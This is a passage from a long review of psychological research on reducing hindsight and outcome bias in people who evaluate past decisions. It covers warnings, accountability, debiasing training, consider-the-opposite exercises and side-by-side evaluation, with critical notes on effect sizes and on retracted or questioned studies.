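A lower estimate is not necessarily more accurate, though. A warning that made jurors play down every risk would also lower their estimates, even when the injury really had been likely. Only a foresight baseline, meaning estimates from people who don't know the outcome, could show whether the warning reduced the bias.

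### Instructions that reduced outcome bias

Clarkson, Emby and Watt (2002) had more success with evaluations of an auditor accused of negligence. The outcome effect was significantly smaller when instructions stressed that it is a mistake in reasoning to let the outcome affect the evaluation, and also when they stressed how serious the evaluation was. This suggested to them that the outcome effect may have both a cognitive and a motivational component.

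The appeal to seriousness resembles the one that failed in Fischhoff's experiment, although a professional's liability is a more serious matter than general-knowledge questions. Clarkson, Emby and Watt's other instruction differed from the failed warnings because it specified which standard evaluators should apply. Fischhoff's participants already knew that they were supposed to answer as if they hadn't seen the answer, and the warning explained why this was difficult and how to do it. Specifying the standard could help people who think that outcomes should count.

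Whether telling evaluators to ignore the outcome works probably depends more on the kind of judgment than on the wording. An evaluator can decide to stop marking the engineer down for the lost data, much as a teacher can decide to ignore spelling when grading an essay, but she can't simply decide to find the loss less foreseeable. An instruction may therefore remove the part of the outcome effect that comes from deliberately judging by results, but leave the part that comes from overestimating how likely the result was. If she still thinks there was a 35% chance of data loss, when people who don't know the outcome say 15%, she will still consider the engineer reckless and believe that the outcome didn't influence her.

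This explanation fits the results, but it needs a direct test in which people receive the same instruction and judge both the probability of harm and the quality of the decision in a single case. Evaluators can also accept the standard and still show the bias, as did most of the students whom Baron and Hershey asked about it.

### Whether professionals resist the bias without help

The legal standard for negligence already requires lawyers and judges to assess conduct by what people could have known at the time. If knowing this rule were enough to prevent bias, they should show little of it. Strohmaier and colleagues tested this in two experiments with a total of 1,729 participants, mostly insolvency lawyers and other specialists in failing companies. After excluding people who had read the case implausibly fast, they had 633 participants in the first study and 836 in the second. Those in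 the first study averaged 21 years' experience, and 87% investigated or decided questions of directors' liability in their work.

Participants read about a new chief executive with a risky plan to rescue a company. Some learned nothing about the result, and others learned that the company went bankrupt. In the second study, a third group learned that the plan had saved the company. A higher rating means that a participant judged the plan to be worse.

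| Judgment | Outcome unknown | After bankruptcy | After rescue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1: rating of the plan (1–11) | 4.83 | 6.19 | – |
| Study 1: chance of bankruptcy | 48.5% | 52.1% | – |
| Study 2: rating of the plan (1–7) | 3.63 | 4.46 | 2.53 |
| Study 2: chance of bankruptcy | 34.0% | 41.9% | – |
| Study 2: chance of rescue | 23.7% | – | 30.7% |

The professionals showed both biases. Learning of the bankruptcy worsened their ratings of the plan by about d = 0.65 in each study, a medium to large effect. The second study also included a group that learned no outcome, which helps show whether failure worsens ratings, success improves them, or both, a question the bypass experiments left open. Compared with that group, people who learned of a failure rated the plan 0.83 points worse and people who learned of a success rated it 1.10 points better, so both outcomes changed the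 ratings, at least in this case.

The shift in probability was much smaller in the first study (d = 0.20) than in the second (d = 0.49). In the first, participants who knew about the bankruptcy were explicitly told to ignore it when estimating how likely it had been. This instruction did not eliminate the shift, and because every participant who knew the outcome received it, there is no comparison group to test whether it reduced the shift. Strohmaier and colleagues think the difference between the studies may instead be due to the questions, since the first study asked only for the chance of bankruptcy, while the second asked participants to divide 100% among three outcomes.

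The results for blame were inconsistent. In the first study, participants who knew about the bankruptcy held the chief executive more responsible for it than those who did not (2.82 against 2.39 on a seven-point scale). In the second, the two groups' ratings were almost the same (3.32 against 3.28), but the participants who had not learned the outcome had read the full description of the bankruptcy as a hypothetical ending before they answered. Imagining a failure in detail may affect blame about as much as learning of a real one, although the two studies also used different questions to measure responsibility.

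Strohmaier and colleagues also found that, in the first study, bankruptcy had a larger effect on ratings of the plan among professionals who believed more strongly in free will (d = 0.62) than among those who believed in it less (d = 0.33). The second study showed the same pattern for bankruptcy but not for rescue. They suggest that people who believe more strongly in free will have a stronger desire to punish, which makes them look for fault after a failure, but they didn't measure that desire directly. If they are right, part of the effect comes from a desire to punish, which a warning about a mistake in reasoning would not address.

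Earlier research on judges is less consistent. *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (Anderson, Jennings and colleagues, 1997) found that judges showed the bias when they evaluated auditors, though one of the remedies tested brought their ratings back to about the level of judges who had heard no outcome. Strohmaier and colleagues also cite a 2005 study in which judges ignored what a police search had found when they decided whether the police had good enough grounds for it, and a 1998 study in which judges were less affected than mock jurors. The meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found no difference between experts and other people. Expertise may help with some legal questions, but an organization can't rely on it to prevent the bias.

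### Training

Training can give people practice and feedback that a written warning can't. The best-known recent example is a detective game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, which Morewedge and colleagues tested in 2015. It covers confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what one already believes), the bias blind spot (failing to see one's own biases) and correspondence bias (attributing people's behavior to their character and neglecting their circumstances). It does not cover hindsight bias or outcome bias. Players make decisions that tend to bring out the three biases. After each level, experts explain the biases, and players get feedback on their choices and solve practice problems. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports that playing the game once reduced all three biases immediately and for up to three months.

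Sellier and colleagues then tested whether the training carried over to a decision that nobody had linked to it. They analyzed how 290 business students in Paris answered a case modeled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Each student had to decide whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. The case seemed to favor racing, but two graphs, read together, showed that the engine was almost certain to fail at that day's temperature. Of the 108 students who had not yet received the training, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The paper's abstract says that trained students were 29% less likely to make the worse choice, but these percentages give a reduction of 13 percentage points, or 19%.

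The students picked their own training dates, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, although the training may have caused that. The difference in decisions remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores and for grades, and when they compared only students who had trained within three days before or after the case (48.0% against 72.7%). This is fairly good evidence that the training improved performance on a new problem. But the problem was a classroom exercise, and the students decided before any outcome was known.

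It is therefore unclear whether the game would help someone who reviews a decision after it has failed. Hindsight bias resembles confirmation bias in that a reviewer who knows about a failure may look mainly for facts that point toward it. However, the trained students improved by giving fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average versus 2.07), and did not give significantly more arguments against it (1.23 versus 1.08). A reviewer who knows the outcome needs to think of reasons the decision could have turned out differently, and the study doesn't show that the training helps people produce opposing arguments.

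Training aimed at hindsight itself might look more like an exercise that Gordon describes from the accounts of colleagues who served in Israeli intelligence. Trainee officers receive disguised versions of the reports available before the surprise attack on Israel in October 1973, and estimate the likelihood of an attack. Year after year they fail to predict it, even though Israelis commonly regard the war as a gross intelligence failure. The exercise lets trainees experience how unclear the evidence was, instead of only being told so in a warning. Pohl and Hell's results with repeated testing are a reason to doubt that it also makes them fairer judges of other people's failures.

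## Making evaluators account for their judgments

Telling evaluators that they will have to justify their judgments to someone reduces some biases, but it didn't reduce the effect of knowing the outcome in the experiments that tested this. The rationale is that people who expect questions should look for weaknesses in their own reasoning.

### When having to justify a judgment helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability weakens biases, strengthens them or has no effect. They concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgments. Few real arrangements meet all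 these conditions. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

An evaluator who knows what her audience thinks can just agree with it. Suppose a reviewer is judging the engineer's update, and she reports to a manager who lost data and has already called the decision reckless. Her safest verdict is "reckless". If she didn't know what the manager thought, she would have to prepare for objections from either side.

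The timing of accountability matters because people who have already committed themselves to a judgment tend to defend it. Tetlock calls this post-decisional bolstering and says it makes people more extreme and rigid. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 essay by Tetlock, describes a study in which people judged a murder trial. Accountability improved their judgments only if they learned of it before they saw the evidence. This is a problem for incident reviews, since people often hear about the failure and start to form an opinion before anyone asks them to review it.

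A good written justification also doesn't prove that the evaluator thought well. Lerner and Tetlock ask whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. The reviewer could decide against the engineer because of the lost data and then write a page about backup policy that never mentions the loss.

### Biases that effort can correct and biases it can't

Kennedy's (1993) dissertation, *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, offers a theory of which biases accountability should reduce. Some biases, which Kennedy calls strategic, arise because people save effort. Kennedy expects these to shrink when people have to justify themselves, because they then have more to gain from careful work. Other biases, called data-related, arise from the information people have in memory or in front of them and from how they use it. Accountability should do little to reduce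 these, because it doesn't change that information.

Kennedy tested one bias of each type. Recency is the tendency to give too much weight to the latest evidence, which people can correct by going back over the earlier evidence. The curse of knowledge is the inability to disregard information one already has, and it includes hindsight bias. Accountability eliminated recency among MBA students. Professional auditors showed no recency even without it. Kennedy suggests this may be because they are used to justifying their judgments at work. Accountability did not reduce the curse of knowledge in either group.

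In 1995 Kennedy published three experiments on the curse of knowledge. In the first two, auditors and MBA students did common audit tasks, evaluating whether a company can stay in business and checking whether the figures in its accounts are plausible. Both groups showed the bias, and accountability again failed to reduce it. In the third experiment, explaining why a particular outcome might not occur eliminated the bias. The first two experiments may share data with the dissertation, so they shouldn't count as fully independent confirmation.

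These results fit the theory. A reviewer who expects questions may reread the engineer's file, but she still knows that the data was lost, so the missing backup stands out each time. An explanation of how the update could have gone smoothly gives her something new to weigh against the loss. However, Kennedy tested the two remedies in separate experiments, so the size of the difference between them is less certain than its direction.

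Under the theory, accountability could more plausibly reduce outcome bias. An evaluator who doesn't want to read forty pages of logs may rate the decision by the data loss instead, which is a strategic bias in Kennedy's sense. If she expects questions about the logs, she will probably read them. This could be why Clarkson, Emby and Watt found a smaller outcome effect when instructions stressed how serious the evaluation was.

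But she can read the logs and still count the loss against the engineer, so her audience's standards matter a great deal. If she answers to people who think outcomes should count, as most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants did, she can give the loss as one of her reasons and expect them to accept it.

### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

People can be required to justify how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or to answer for how it turned out (outcome accountability). A 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two using judgments about other people's attitudes. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that process accountability produced better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that they matched more closely how often the judgments were right. Other experiments found that process accountability made people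 less likely to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent.

One explanation is that people held accountable for outcomes feel more stress and get no guidance. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compare outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player. People held accountable for their process know that a defensible procedure will protect them even if they are unlucky.

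Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) point out that process accountability leads people to use more information, but that in the Siegel-Jacobs and Yates study it also led them to consider irrelevant information more often. They suggest that it may help only when a task requires people to weigh and combine all the information. This is a drawback in reviews of failures, because people judging whether a decision was sound often need to disregard the outcome.

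Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory results carry over to organizations. Participants in the process groups usually didn't know which procedures their audience preferred, so they had to think broadly. Employees usually do know, and may follow the approved procedure even if it is bad. The process groups also tended to be interviewed about their reasoning, while many of the outcome groups got only a bonus for accuracy, so some of the benefit of process accountability may have come from being treated with respect.

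A much longer experiment favored outcome accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 people to different forms of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. Participants all received the same forecasting training and could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

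Forecasters in the outcome groups received scores for accuracy, while those in the process groups received scores for their method. Half of the process score came from measures of activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included. The other half came from other forecasters, who rated how useful the written reasoning was and how well it applied the training. Hybrid groups received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

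Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2. These are the scores for the average forecast in each condition:

| Accountability | Mean Brier score (lower is better) |
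| --- | --- |
| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Outcome and process | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

The difference between outcome and process accountability was small (d = 0.23) but statistically significant. But forecasters under process accountability wrote explanations that did more to improve their readers' accuracy. A separate group with no accountability scored much worse (0.411), but its members came from a different recruitment drive and received neither training nor feedback. Training made no significant difference in another comparison, so the lack of feedback may explain part of that gap.

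The tournament is not a direct guide to reviewing past decisions, because later events show whether a forecast was right but not whether the engineer was negligent. An organization that held reviewers accountable for outcomes might blame them when someone they had cleared caused another accident, which would make harsh verdicts safer for reviewers than lenient ones.

A better standard would be estimates from colleagues who don't know the outcome. They could read a sample of the case files with the ending removed, and the organization could score reviewers by how close they came to those estimates. This would reward the skill reviewers need, but it is an extrapolation from the tournament. Pohl and Hell also found that repeated testing did not reduce hindsight bias, which is a reason for caution.

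### What to tell evaluators

Most of the evidence for accountability comes from biases other than hindsight and outcome bias:

| Instruction | What the evidence shows |
| --- | --- |
| "You will have to justify your judgment." | Removed recency in MBA students, but did not reduce the curse of knowledge |
| The same, given before the evidence, with an audience of unknown views | Encouraged self-critical thinking and improved judgments of a murder trial |
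| "You will have to explain how you reached your judgment." | Improved calibration and reduced investment in failing projects |
| "We will score your judgment for accuracy." | Improved forecasts of events that had not yet happened |
| "Explain why this outcome might not have occurred." | Eliminated the curse of knowledge in Kennedy's third experiment |

Only the first and last rows come from direct tests of whether people can disregard what they know. The instruction in the last row worked, but it gives people a mental task and doesn't depend on an audience. An organization could combine the task with an audience by telling reviewers that someone will ask for their counter-explanation, which might at least make them write one. For outcome bias, the closest direct support comes from Clarkson, Emby and Watt's instruction appealing to the seriousness of the evaluation, which did not necessarily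 require anyone to justify a rating.

The other results may not carry over. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* notes that accountability reduces bias only when people hear about it before the task and the bias comes from neglecting relevant cues or not attending to how they decide. Reviewers who know the outcome give at least that cue too much weight, rather than too little. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, neither process nor outcome accountability reduced people's tendency to judge others' moral character in line with their own interests. The same paper cites a meta-analysis of performance ratings in which the effect of accountability varied greatly, depending, for example, on whether raters answered to a superior or to the person they were rating.

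There is still a case for giving evaluators early notice and a neutral audience, since both take little effort and may prevent a reviewer from adopting her manager's view or defending a first impression. Patil and colleagues also suggest that small changes in wording matter, such as asking evaluators to "help us to understand why you see things as you do" instead of telling them to defend their views. Researchers have not yet fully studied the effects of such wording.

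In Markman and Tetlock's *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, people under process accountability, who had to account for how they decided, distinguished more sharply between winning clearly and almost losing, and between losing clearly and almost winning, than people who had to account only for their results. They seem to have paid more attention to what had almost happened. But they were reacting to their own results, so it is unclear whether they would have judged someone else's decision more fairly.

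### What ratings teach the people being rated

A supervisor who rates staff by results makes them accountable for outcomes, even if the organization says it values good process. Auditing is a well-studied example. Auditors are supposed to show professional skepticism, which means questioning the evidence and following up signs of significant error or fraud in a company's accounts. Many of these investigations find no problem, even when they were justified.

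In an experiment reported in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) found that evaluators penalized auditors whose skepticism was appropriate but didn't uncover a misstatement. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the study in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* and again found that evaluators rewarded staff whose appropriate skepticism uncovered a misstatement and penalized staff whose equally appropriate skepticism did not. They also tried to reduce the effect but were unable to.

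The skepticism was appropriate in both cases, so evaluators can't justify the penalty by pointing out that auditors who find nothing are sometimes chasing trivial discrepancies. The evaluators were auditors themselves, and if Kennedy is right that auditing accustoms people to justifying their work, that habit didn't protect them from the outcome effect.

Suppose a junior auditor notices an odd jump in revenue, and one in ten such red flags leads to a misstatement (all numbers here are invented). Her supervisor gives a rating of 8 out of 10 for finding a misstatement, 5 for investigating and finding nothing, and 6 for finishing on time without investigating. Her expected rating is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.3 if she investigates and 6 if she doesn't, provided nobody discovers a missed misstatement before the rating. Under this scheme, investigating gives her a higher expected rating only when the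 chance of a misstatement is above one in three. The firm may want her to follow up much weaker signs than that, because a missed fraud can cost it far more than a few wasted days.

In three experiments reported in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found that rewarding auditors for justified investigations, whatever they find, can backfire. Auditors treated a reward for a fruitless investigation as a better result than they had expected. They then became more cautious, as people often do when they feel they are ahead and have something to lose. On later tasks they were less sensitive to red flags and less willing to report severe ones to their managers. When a supervisor consistently rewarded such investigations, however, auditors became less risk-averse and more skeptical. Staff apparently see a single reward as luck, and need a consistent record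 before they believe that the next fruitless investigation won't count against them.

Supervisors who reward the process still have to check that it was a good one. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe how people game both outcome and process accountability. Managers at the food company Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, shifted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. Under process accountability, people may put their effort into looking rigorous. An auditor who gets credit for every investigation could pursue discrepancies that don't matter, so the supervisor has to decide whether each red flag deserves extra hours, ideally when the auditor first raises it and neither of them knows what the investigation will find.

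## Asking evaluators how things could have turned out otherwise

Asking evaluators to explain in writing how a different outcome could have come about has a better record against hindsight bias than warnings or accountability. This method, called consider-the-opposite, usually reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. Nearly all the experiments measured how likely or unsurprising an outcome seemed, so there is much less evidence that the method makes people rate decisions more fairly.

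### What the evaluator does

The evaluator reads the whole case, including the outcome, and then writes one or more reasons why it could have ended differently. After that, she estimates how likely the outcome had been and rates the decision. Someone reviewing the engineer's update, for example, would learn that the company lost its data and then answer a question such as "How could this update have gone smoothly?" She might write that the same update had caused no trouble on similar servers, and that this server had run without errors for months.

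Some researchers ask evaluators to explain the opposite result, some ask for a reason supporting each possible result, and some ask for an explanation of any other result. Roese and Vohs describe a related exercise, in which people look for alternative causes of the outcome that did occur. For example, a reviewer might suggest that a faulty disk destroyed the data. This could stop her from fixing on the missing backup, but thinking of more ways to lose data could also make the loss seem more likely, so this exercise is not interchangeable with explaining a different outcome.

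### Why writing reasons should help

Knowing an outcome makes the facts that fit it stand out. Gordon notes that Fischhoff called this process "creeping determinism". For example, a reviewer who knows about the data loss notices the missing backup but overlooks the months without errors.

Explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment by Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz, in which people read psychiatric case histories and explained why the patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still came to think it more probable. Other people's explanations have a similar effect. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1995 study by Wong, whose participants read about studies of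 teaching methods, some with the real result and some with its opposite. Both kinds of result seemed more obvious when they came with an explanation. An incident report that opens with a root cause may therefore strengthen hindsight bias before the reviewer reads the logs.

Consider-the-opposite uses the same tendency in the other direction. Once the reviewer has explained how the update could have gone smoothly, she also has those reasons in mind when she makes her estimate. If she is only warned that her judgment is off, she has no facts to correct it with.

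The method might also reduce outcome bias, if Baron and Hershey are right that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against a decision. But it can't help an evaluator who remembers every argument and thinks that results should count.

### What the experiments found

Slovic and Fischhoff tested the method in 1977. Their participants read how several scientific experiments worked. Some learned the results, while others considered the same results as hypothetical. People who knew the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to recur if someone repeated the experiment. Both groups were judging the same results, so the value of a result as evidence of what a repeat would show can't explain this gap. When Slovic and Fischhoff asked people who knew the results to explain how the experiment could have come out the opposite way, the gap shrank but did not close.

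The bias in that study has been replicated. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 608 participants and a mean effect of d = 0.40. The atlas lists no replication of the remedy.

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), the best-known paper on the method, studied how people read new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality, rather than hindsight. Its two experiments had 150 participants in total. In the experiment on evidence, people with firm views on the death penalty read research about whether it deters murder. Some had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favored the other side. They read the evidence less one-sidedly than people who were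 only told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This supports the idea that a specific mental task works better than an appeal to fairness, but the participants were defending opinions they already held, which a reviewer of an unfamiliar incident may not be doing.

*Eliminating the hindsight bias* (Arkes, Faust, Guilmette and Hart, 1988) comes closer to a real review because its participants were professionals judging a realistic case. It gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each diagnosis without knowing which was correct. Others learned the correct one and gave the probabilities they would have assigned had they not known. In both conditions, some participants also had to write one reason why each diagnosis might be correct. Among those who knew the correct diagnosis, fewer showed the bias if they had written reasons.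 Later researchers describe this result as a reduction in the bias rather than the elimination claimed in the title. The exercise required only three short reasons from each participant.

Because the neuropsychologists had to give reasons for every diagnosis, including the reported one, the instructions didn't hint that the reported diagnosis had been unlikely. Asking for reasons on only one side could make people overcorrect, or reveal what answer the experimenter wants. Lord and colleagues argued that their own experiments didn't have the second problem. In Kennedy's third experiment, explaining why an outcome might not occur eliminated the curse of knowledge, which suggests that one-sided requests can work too.

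The method has also helped experts with anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number that people have just seen, even a poor one. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer had experts list arguments against such a number, and the experts' estimates moved less toward it. In a further study, the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive, which suggests that the counterarguments offset the anchor's influence rather than preventing it. If so, they could also push an estimate too far the other way.

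Two recent experiments are harder to interpret. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues gave 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students short accounts of four studies, such as one on early television viewing and delayed language. Some participants learned the results, some learned the results and an explanation, and some learned neither. All of them explained how each study could have come out differently, then rated how surprising the actual result was and how likely it was to replicate. The three groups differed significantly in only 2 of 16 comparisons. Munnich and colleagues speculate that explaining an alternative had removed the bias from everyone.

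That is possible, but every participant did the exercise, so the study can't show whether these materials would otherwise have produced a bias. The participants who didn't know the results had also begun by explaining why the actual result might occur. Explaining a result can by itself make it seem more likely, as the psychiatric case histories showed, so the gap may have closed partly because the uninformed group's judgments moved toward those of the informed groups.

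### Which alternative to ask about

When a case has only two possible endings, the alternative is the opposite outcome, but most incidents could have ended in many ways. The update might have gone smoothly, failed and left the data intact, or destroyed one day's files that someone could retype. Hirt and Markman tested whether the alternative has to be the opposite outcome for the method to work, and used the answer to work out why the method helps.

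People who have explained two opposite outcomes may give an answer near the middle of the scale for three possible reasons. They might average the two outcomes. They might become confused and retreat to the middle. Or, having found one alternative plausible, they might imagine others that nobody had asked about, and then choose the outcome that is easiest to imagine. Using two opposite outcomes can't separate these explanations, since all three may produce an answer near the middle.

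Three outcomes can. Hirt and Markman use the example of a child in special education who joins an ordinary class and whose grades may improve, stay the same or fall. Suppose some people explain an improvement and then no change, while others explain a decline and then no change. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Forecasts of the two groups | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
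| Averaging | More optimistic among those who explained an improvement | High |
| Confusion | The same, at the middle of the scale | Low |
| Imagining further alternatives | The same, at whichever outcome is easiest to imagine | High |

In Hirt and Markman's first two studies, explaining a second outcome reduced the bias whether or not it was the opposite of the first, and the results indicated that people had also considered other alternatives on their own. In the third study, how well the method worked depended on how plausible people found the alternative. Participants were forecasting hypothetical events, so none of them knew a real outcome. If the finding carries over to hindsight, a reviewer should explain an ending that could easily have happened, even if it is only slightly better than the real one. Explaining a far-fetched escape, such as a stranger happening to have copied the whole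 server, might persuade her that the loss was almost certain.

The alternative should also keep the decision the same. Many people who hear about an accident first think of what someone could have done differently, such as "If the engineer had waited for the backup, the company would still have its data." That thought also explains the loss, and it makes the engineer look responsible. Roese (2004), in *Twisted pair*, a review of research on hindsight and on thoughts about what might have been, concludes that such thoughts can make an event seem more inevitable when they explain it well. The reviewer should instead imagine the engineer making the same choice with the same information, and the data surviving.

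### Whether long lists backfire

In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker reported that asking people for more reasons a case could have ended differently worked less well than asking for fewer. This is surprising if the method works by bringing reasons to mind. They argued that people notice how hard it is to think of reasons, as well as what the reasons are. Someone who struggles to find a tenth may conclude that there weren't many, and that the actual outcome was close to inevitable.

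The idea comes from a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues. People who had to recall 12 examples of their own assertive behavior rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall 6. The pattern reversed when participants could blame the difficulty of recalling examples on background music that was supposedly distracting.

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker used Fischhoff's passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas. In their first experiment, with 56 students, some learned that one side had won and had to list either 2 or 10 thoughts about how the other side could have won. They then estimated the probability that the other side could have won. Their estimates averaged 44.7% after 2 thoughts and 24.1% after 10. Students who had not learned the outcome gave an average estimate of 55.2%.

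The second experiment, with 79 students, added a group that knew the winner but listed nothing. This time everyone estimated the chance of the reported outcome, and those who knew it had to answer as if they didn't.

| Group | Mean probability of the reported outcome | Points above the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not know the outcome | 48.3% | – |
| Knew it, listed nothing | 58.2% | 9.9 |
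| Knew it, asked for 2 thoughts | 54.3% | 6.0 |
| Knew it, asked for 10 thoughts | 68.0% | 19.7 |

Asking students to list ten thoughts doubled the bias. They listed 8.8 on average and rated the task's difficulty at a median of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for students who had to list two.

These experiments are only weak evidence that a short list works, though they are often taken to show it. In the second experiment, listing two thoughts lowered the estimate by 3.9 points compared with listing nothing. The difference was not significant, and a rough 95% interval runs from a 13-point reduction to a 5-point increase. Sanna and colleagues emphasize that the two-thought groups did not differ significantly from students who didn't know the outcome. But in the first experiment, the difference between those groups was 10.5 points, about as large as the average shift in Fischhoff's original study.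 With about 20 students in each group, a difference must be around d = 0.9 for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiments could easily have missed both a benefit of realistic size and a remaining bias.

Sanna and Schwarz (2003), in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, tested the role of difficulty more directly. They asked people to list either 4 or 12 ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have ended differently. Listing 12 felt difficult and increased the bias, but the bias tended to shrink when participants blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. This fits the theory well, because a person who thinks "I don't know much about football" has no reason to conclude that the game could only have ended one way.

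### How far to trust the backfire

The lead researcher's record is a reason for serious doubt. Lawrence Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012, after the psychologist Uri Simonsohn presented evidence of odd statistical patterns in Sanna's work. Journals have retracted eight of Sanna's papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*. One was about feelings of ease in judgments of the past, a subject very close to that of the hindsight experiments.

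The hindsight papers themselves had not been retracted when the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack examined them in a blog post, *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (Replication Index, 2021). A meta-analysis of research on ease of retrieval had included nine effects from six of Sanna's papers, three of them on hindsight. All nine were larger than one standard deviation, and Schimmack calculated that they were very unlikely to be so much larger than other researchers' results by chance alone. He also found no credible replications of the experiments.

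Norbert Schwarz, who wrote the hindsight papers with Sanna, replied in the comments that he had no reason to think the pattern would fail to replicate. He argued that the theory predicts only the direction of the effect, and that its size depends on the topic and on what people know about it. He also said he was not present when the experiments were run. His point about size could explain why a few of the effects were unusually large, but it is less convincing when all nine were. This doesn't prove that the hindsight data are false, but nobody should rely on them without an independent replication.

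The wider theory has mixed support. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 582 effects from 263 studies in which the ease of producing examples might affect a judgment. The average effect was medium-sized in the standard comparison of few and many examples, but publication bias (journals' tendency to print positive results) accounted for up to a third of it. Schimmack argues in *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (Replication Index, 2021) that publication bias can explain all the significant results, leaving no support for the effect.

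*Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021) reports three studies of eyewitness judgments, including confidence, and an attempt to repeat the 1991 experiment on assertiveness, with 661 participants. Longer lists usually felt harder to produce, as the theory predicts, but there was no evidence that they changed people's confidence or their ratings of their own assertiveness. If people notice the difficulty but draw no conclusion from it, the difficulty cannot explain the backfire.

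Even if the backfire is real, reviewers are sometimes right to treat difficulty in thinking of alternatives as a clue. An experienced engineer who tries hard but can't think of how an update could have gone smoothly has learned something about how dangerous it was. The inference is mistaken when the difficulty comes from having to list many alternatives or from the reviewer's own ignorance. The difficulty should seldom arise when a failure was a real surprise, because reviewers can use the outcome everyone expected as the alternative. Gordon notes some evidence that hindsight bias is especially strong for surprising outcomes and for bad ones, so counter-explanations also have the most bias to correct in these cases.

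### Judging two cases side by side

An evaluator can read another ending instead of imagining one. She would rate two versions of the engineer's file, identical except that the data survives in one of them. Baron and Hershey's 1988 experiments give some reason to expect this to help, because students who saw both versions of a medical case often gave them the same rating.

Identical ratings can still be inaccurate. In the invented example, people who didn't know the outcome rated the decision 6.0, and people who knew about the loss rated it 4.0. A reviewer might read about the loss first, rate the decision 4, and then give the successful version a 4 to be consistent. Her outcome effect would be zero, but both ratings would be two points too low. If she had read the successful version first, she might have given both a 6.5. Matched files are therefore better for finding out whether an organization's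 reviewers are biased than for deciding what rating the engineer deserves.

Comparing cases can also increase outcome bias when the cases differ in more than the outcome. In *Overcoming the outcome bias*, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had participants evaluate a person whose fair intentions led to a bad result, a person whose selfish intentions led to a good result, or both together. People who saw both gave more weight to the results, although the researchers had expected joint evaluation to draw attention to intentions. The same happened when participants rewarded and punished the two people, and when they divided money between investment managers. In the last experiment, drawing attention to intentions before people learned the results helped joint evaluators overcome the bias.

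One of the four authors is Francesca Gino, whose 2010 paper on outcomes and ethics can no longer be used as evidence. According to Many Co-Authors, Harvard University placed her on leave in June 2023 and requested the retraction of four of her articles over concerns about data tampering, which she denies. The 2016 paper seems more reliable. Her three co-authors state on Many Co-Authors that Ovul Sezer and Ting Zhang collected and analyzed all the data, and that only those two had access to the surveys and data files. The result also contradicted the team's prediction, which makes it less likely that they skewed the analysis toward what they hoped to find. The result still needs an independent replication, but there is no particular reason to discard it.

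Sezer and colleagues did not test matched files, since the two people in their study differed in both intentions and results. Their finding applies more directly to the common practice of comparing one employee's failure this month with a colleague's success on another project. Results are easier to compare across such cases than reasoning, so a manager may end up ranking people by luck.

### Whether the habit lasts

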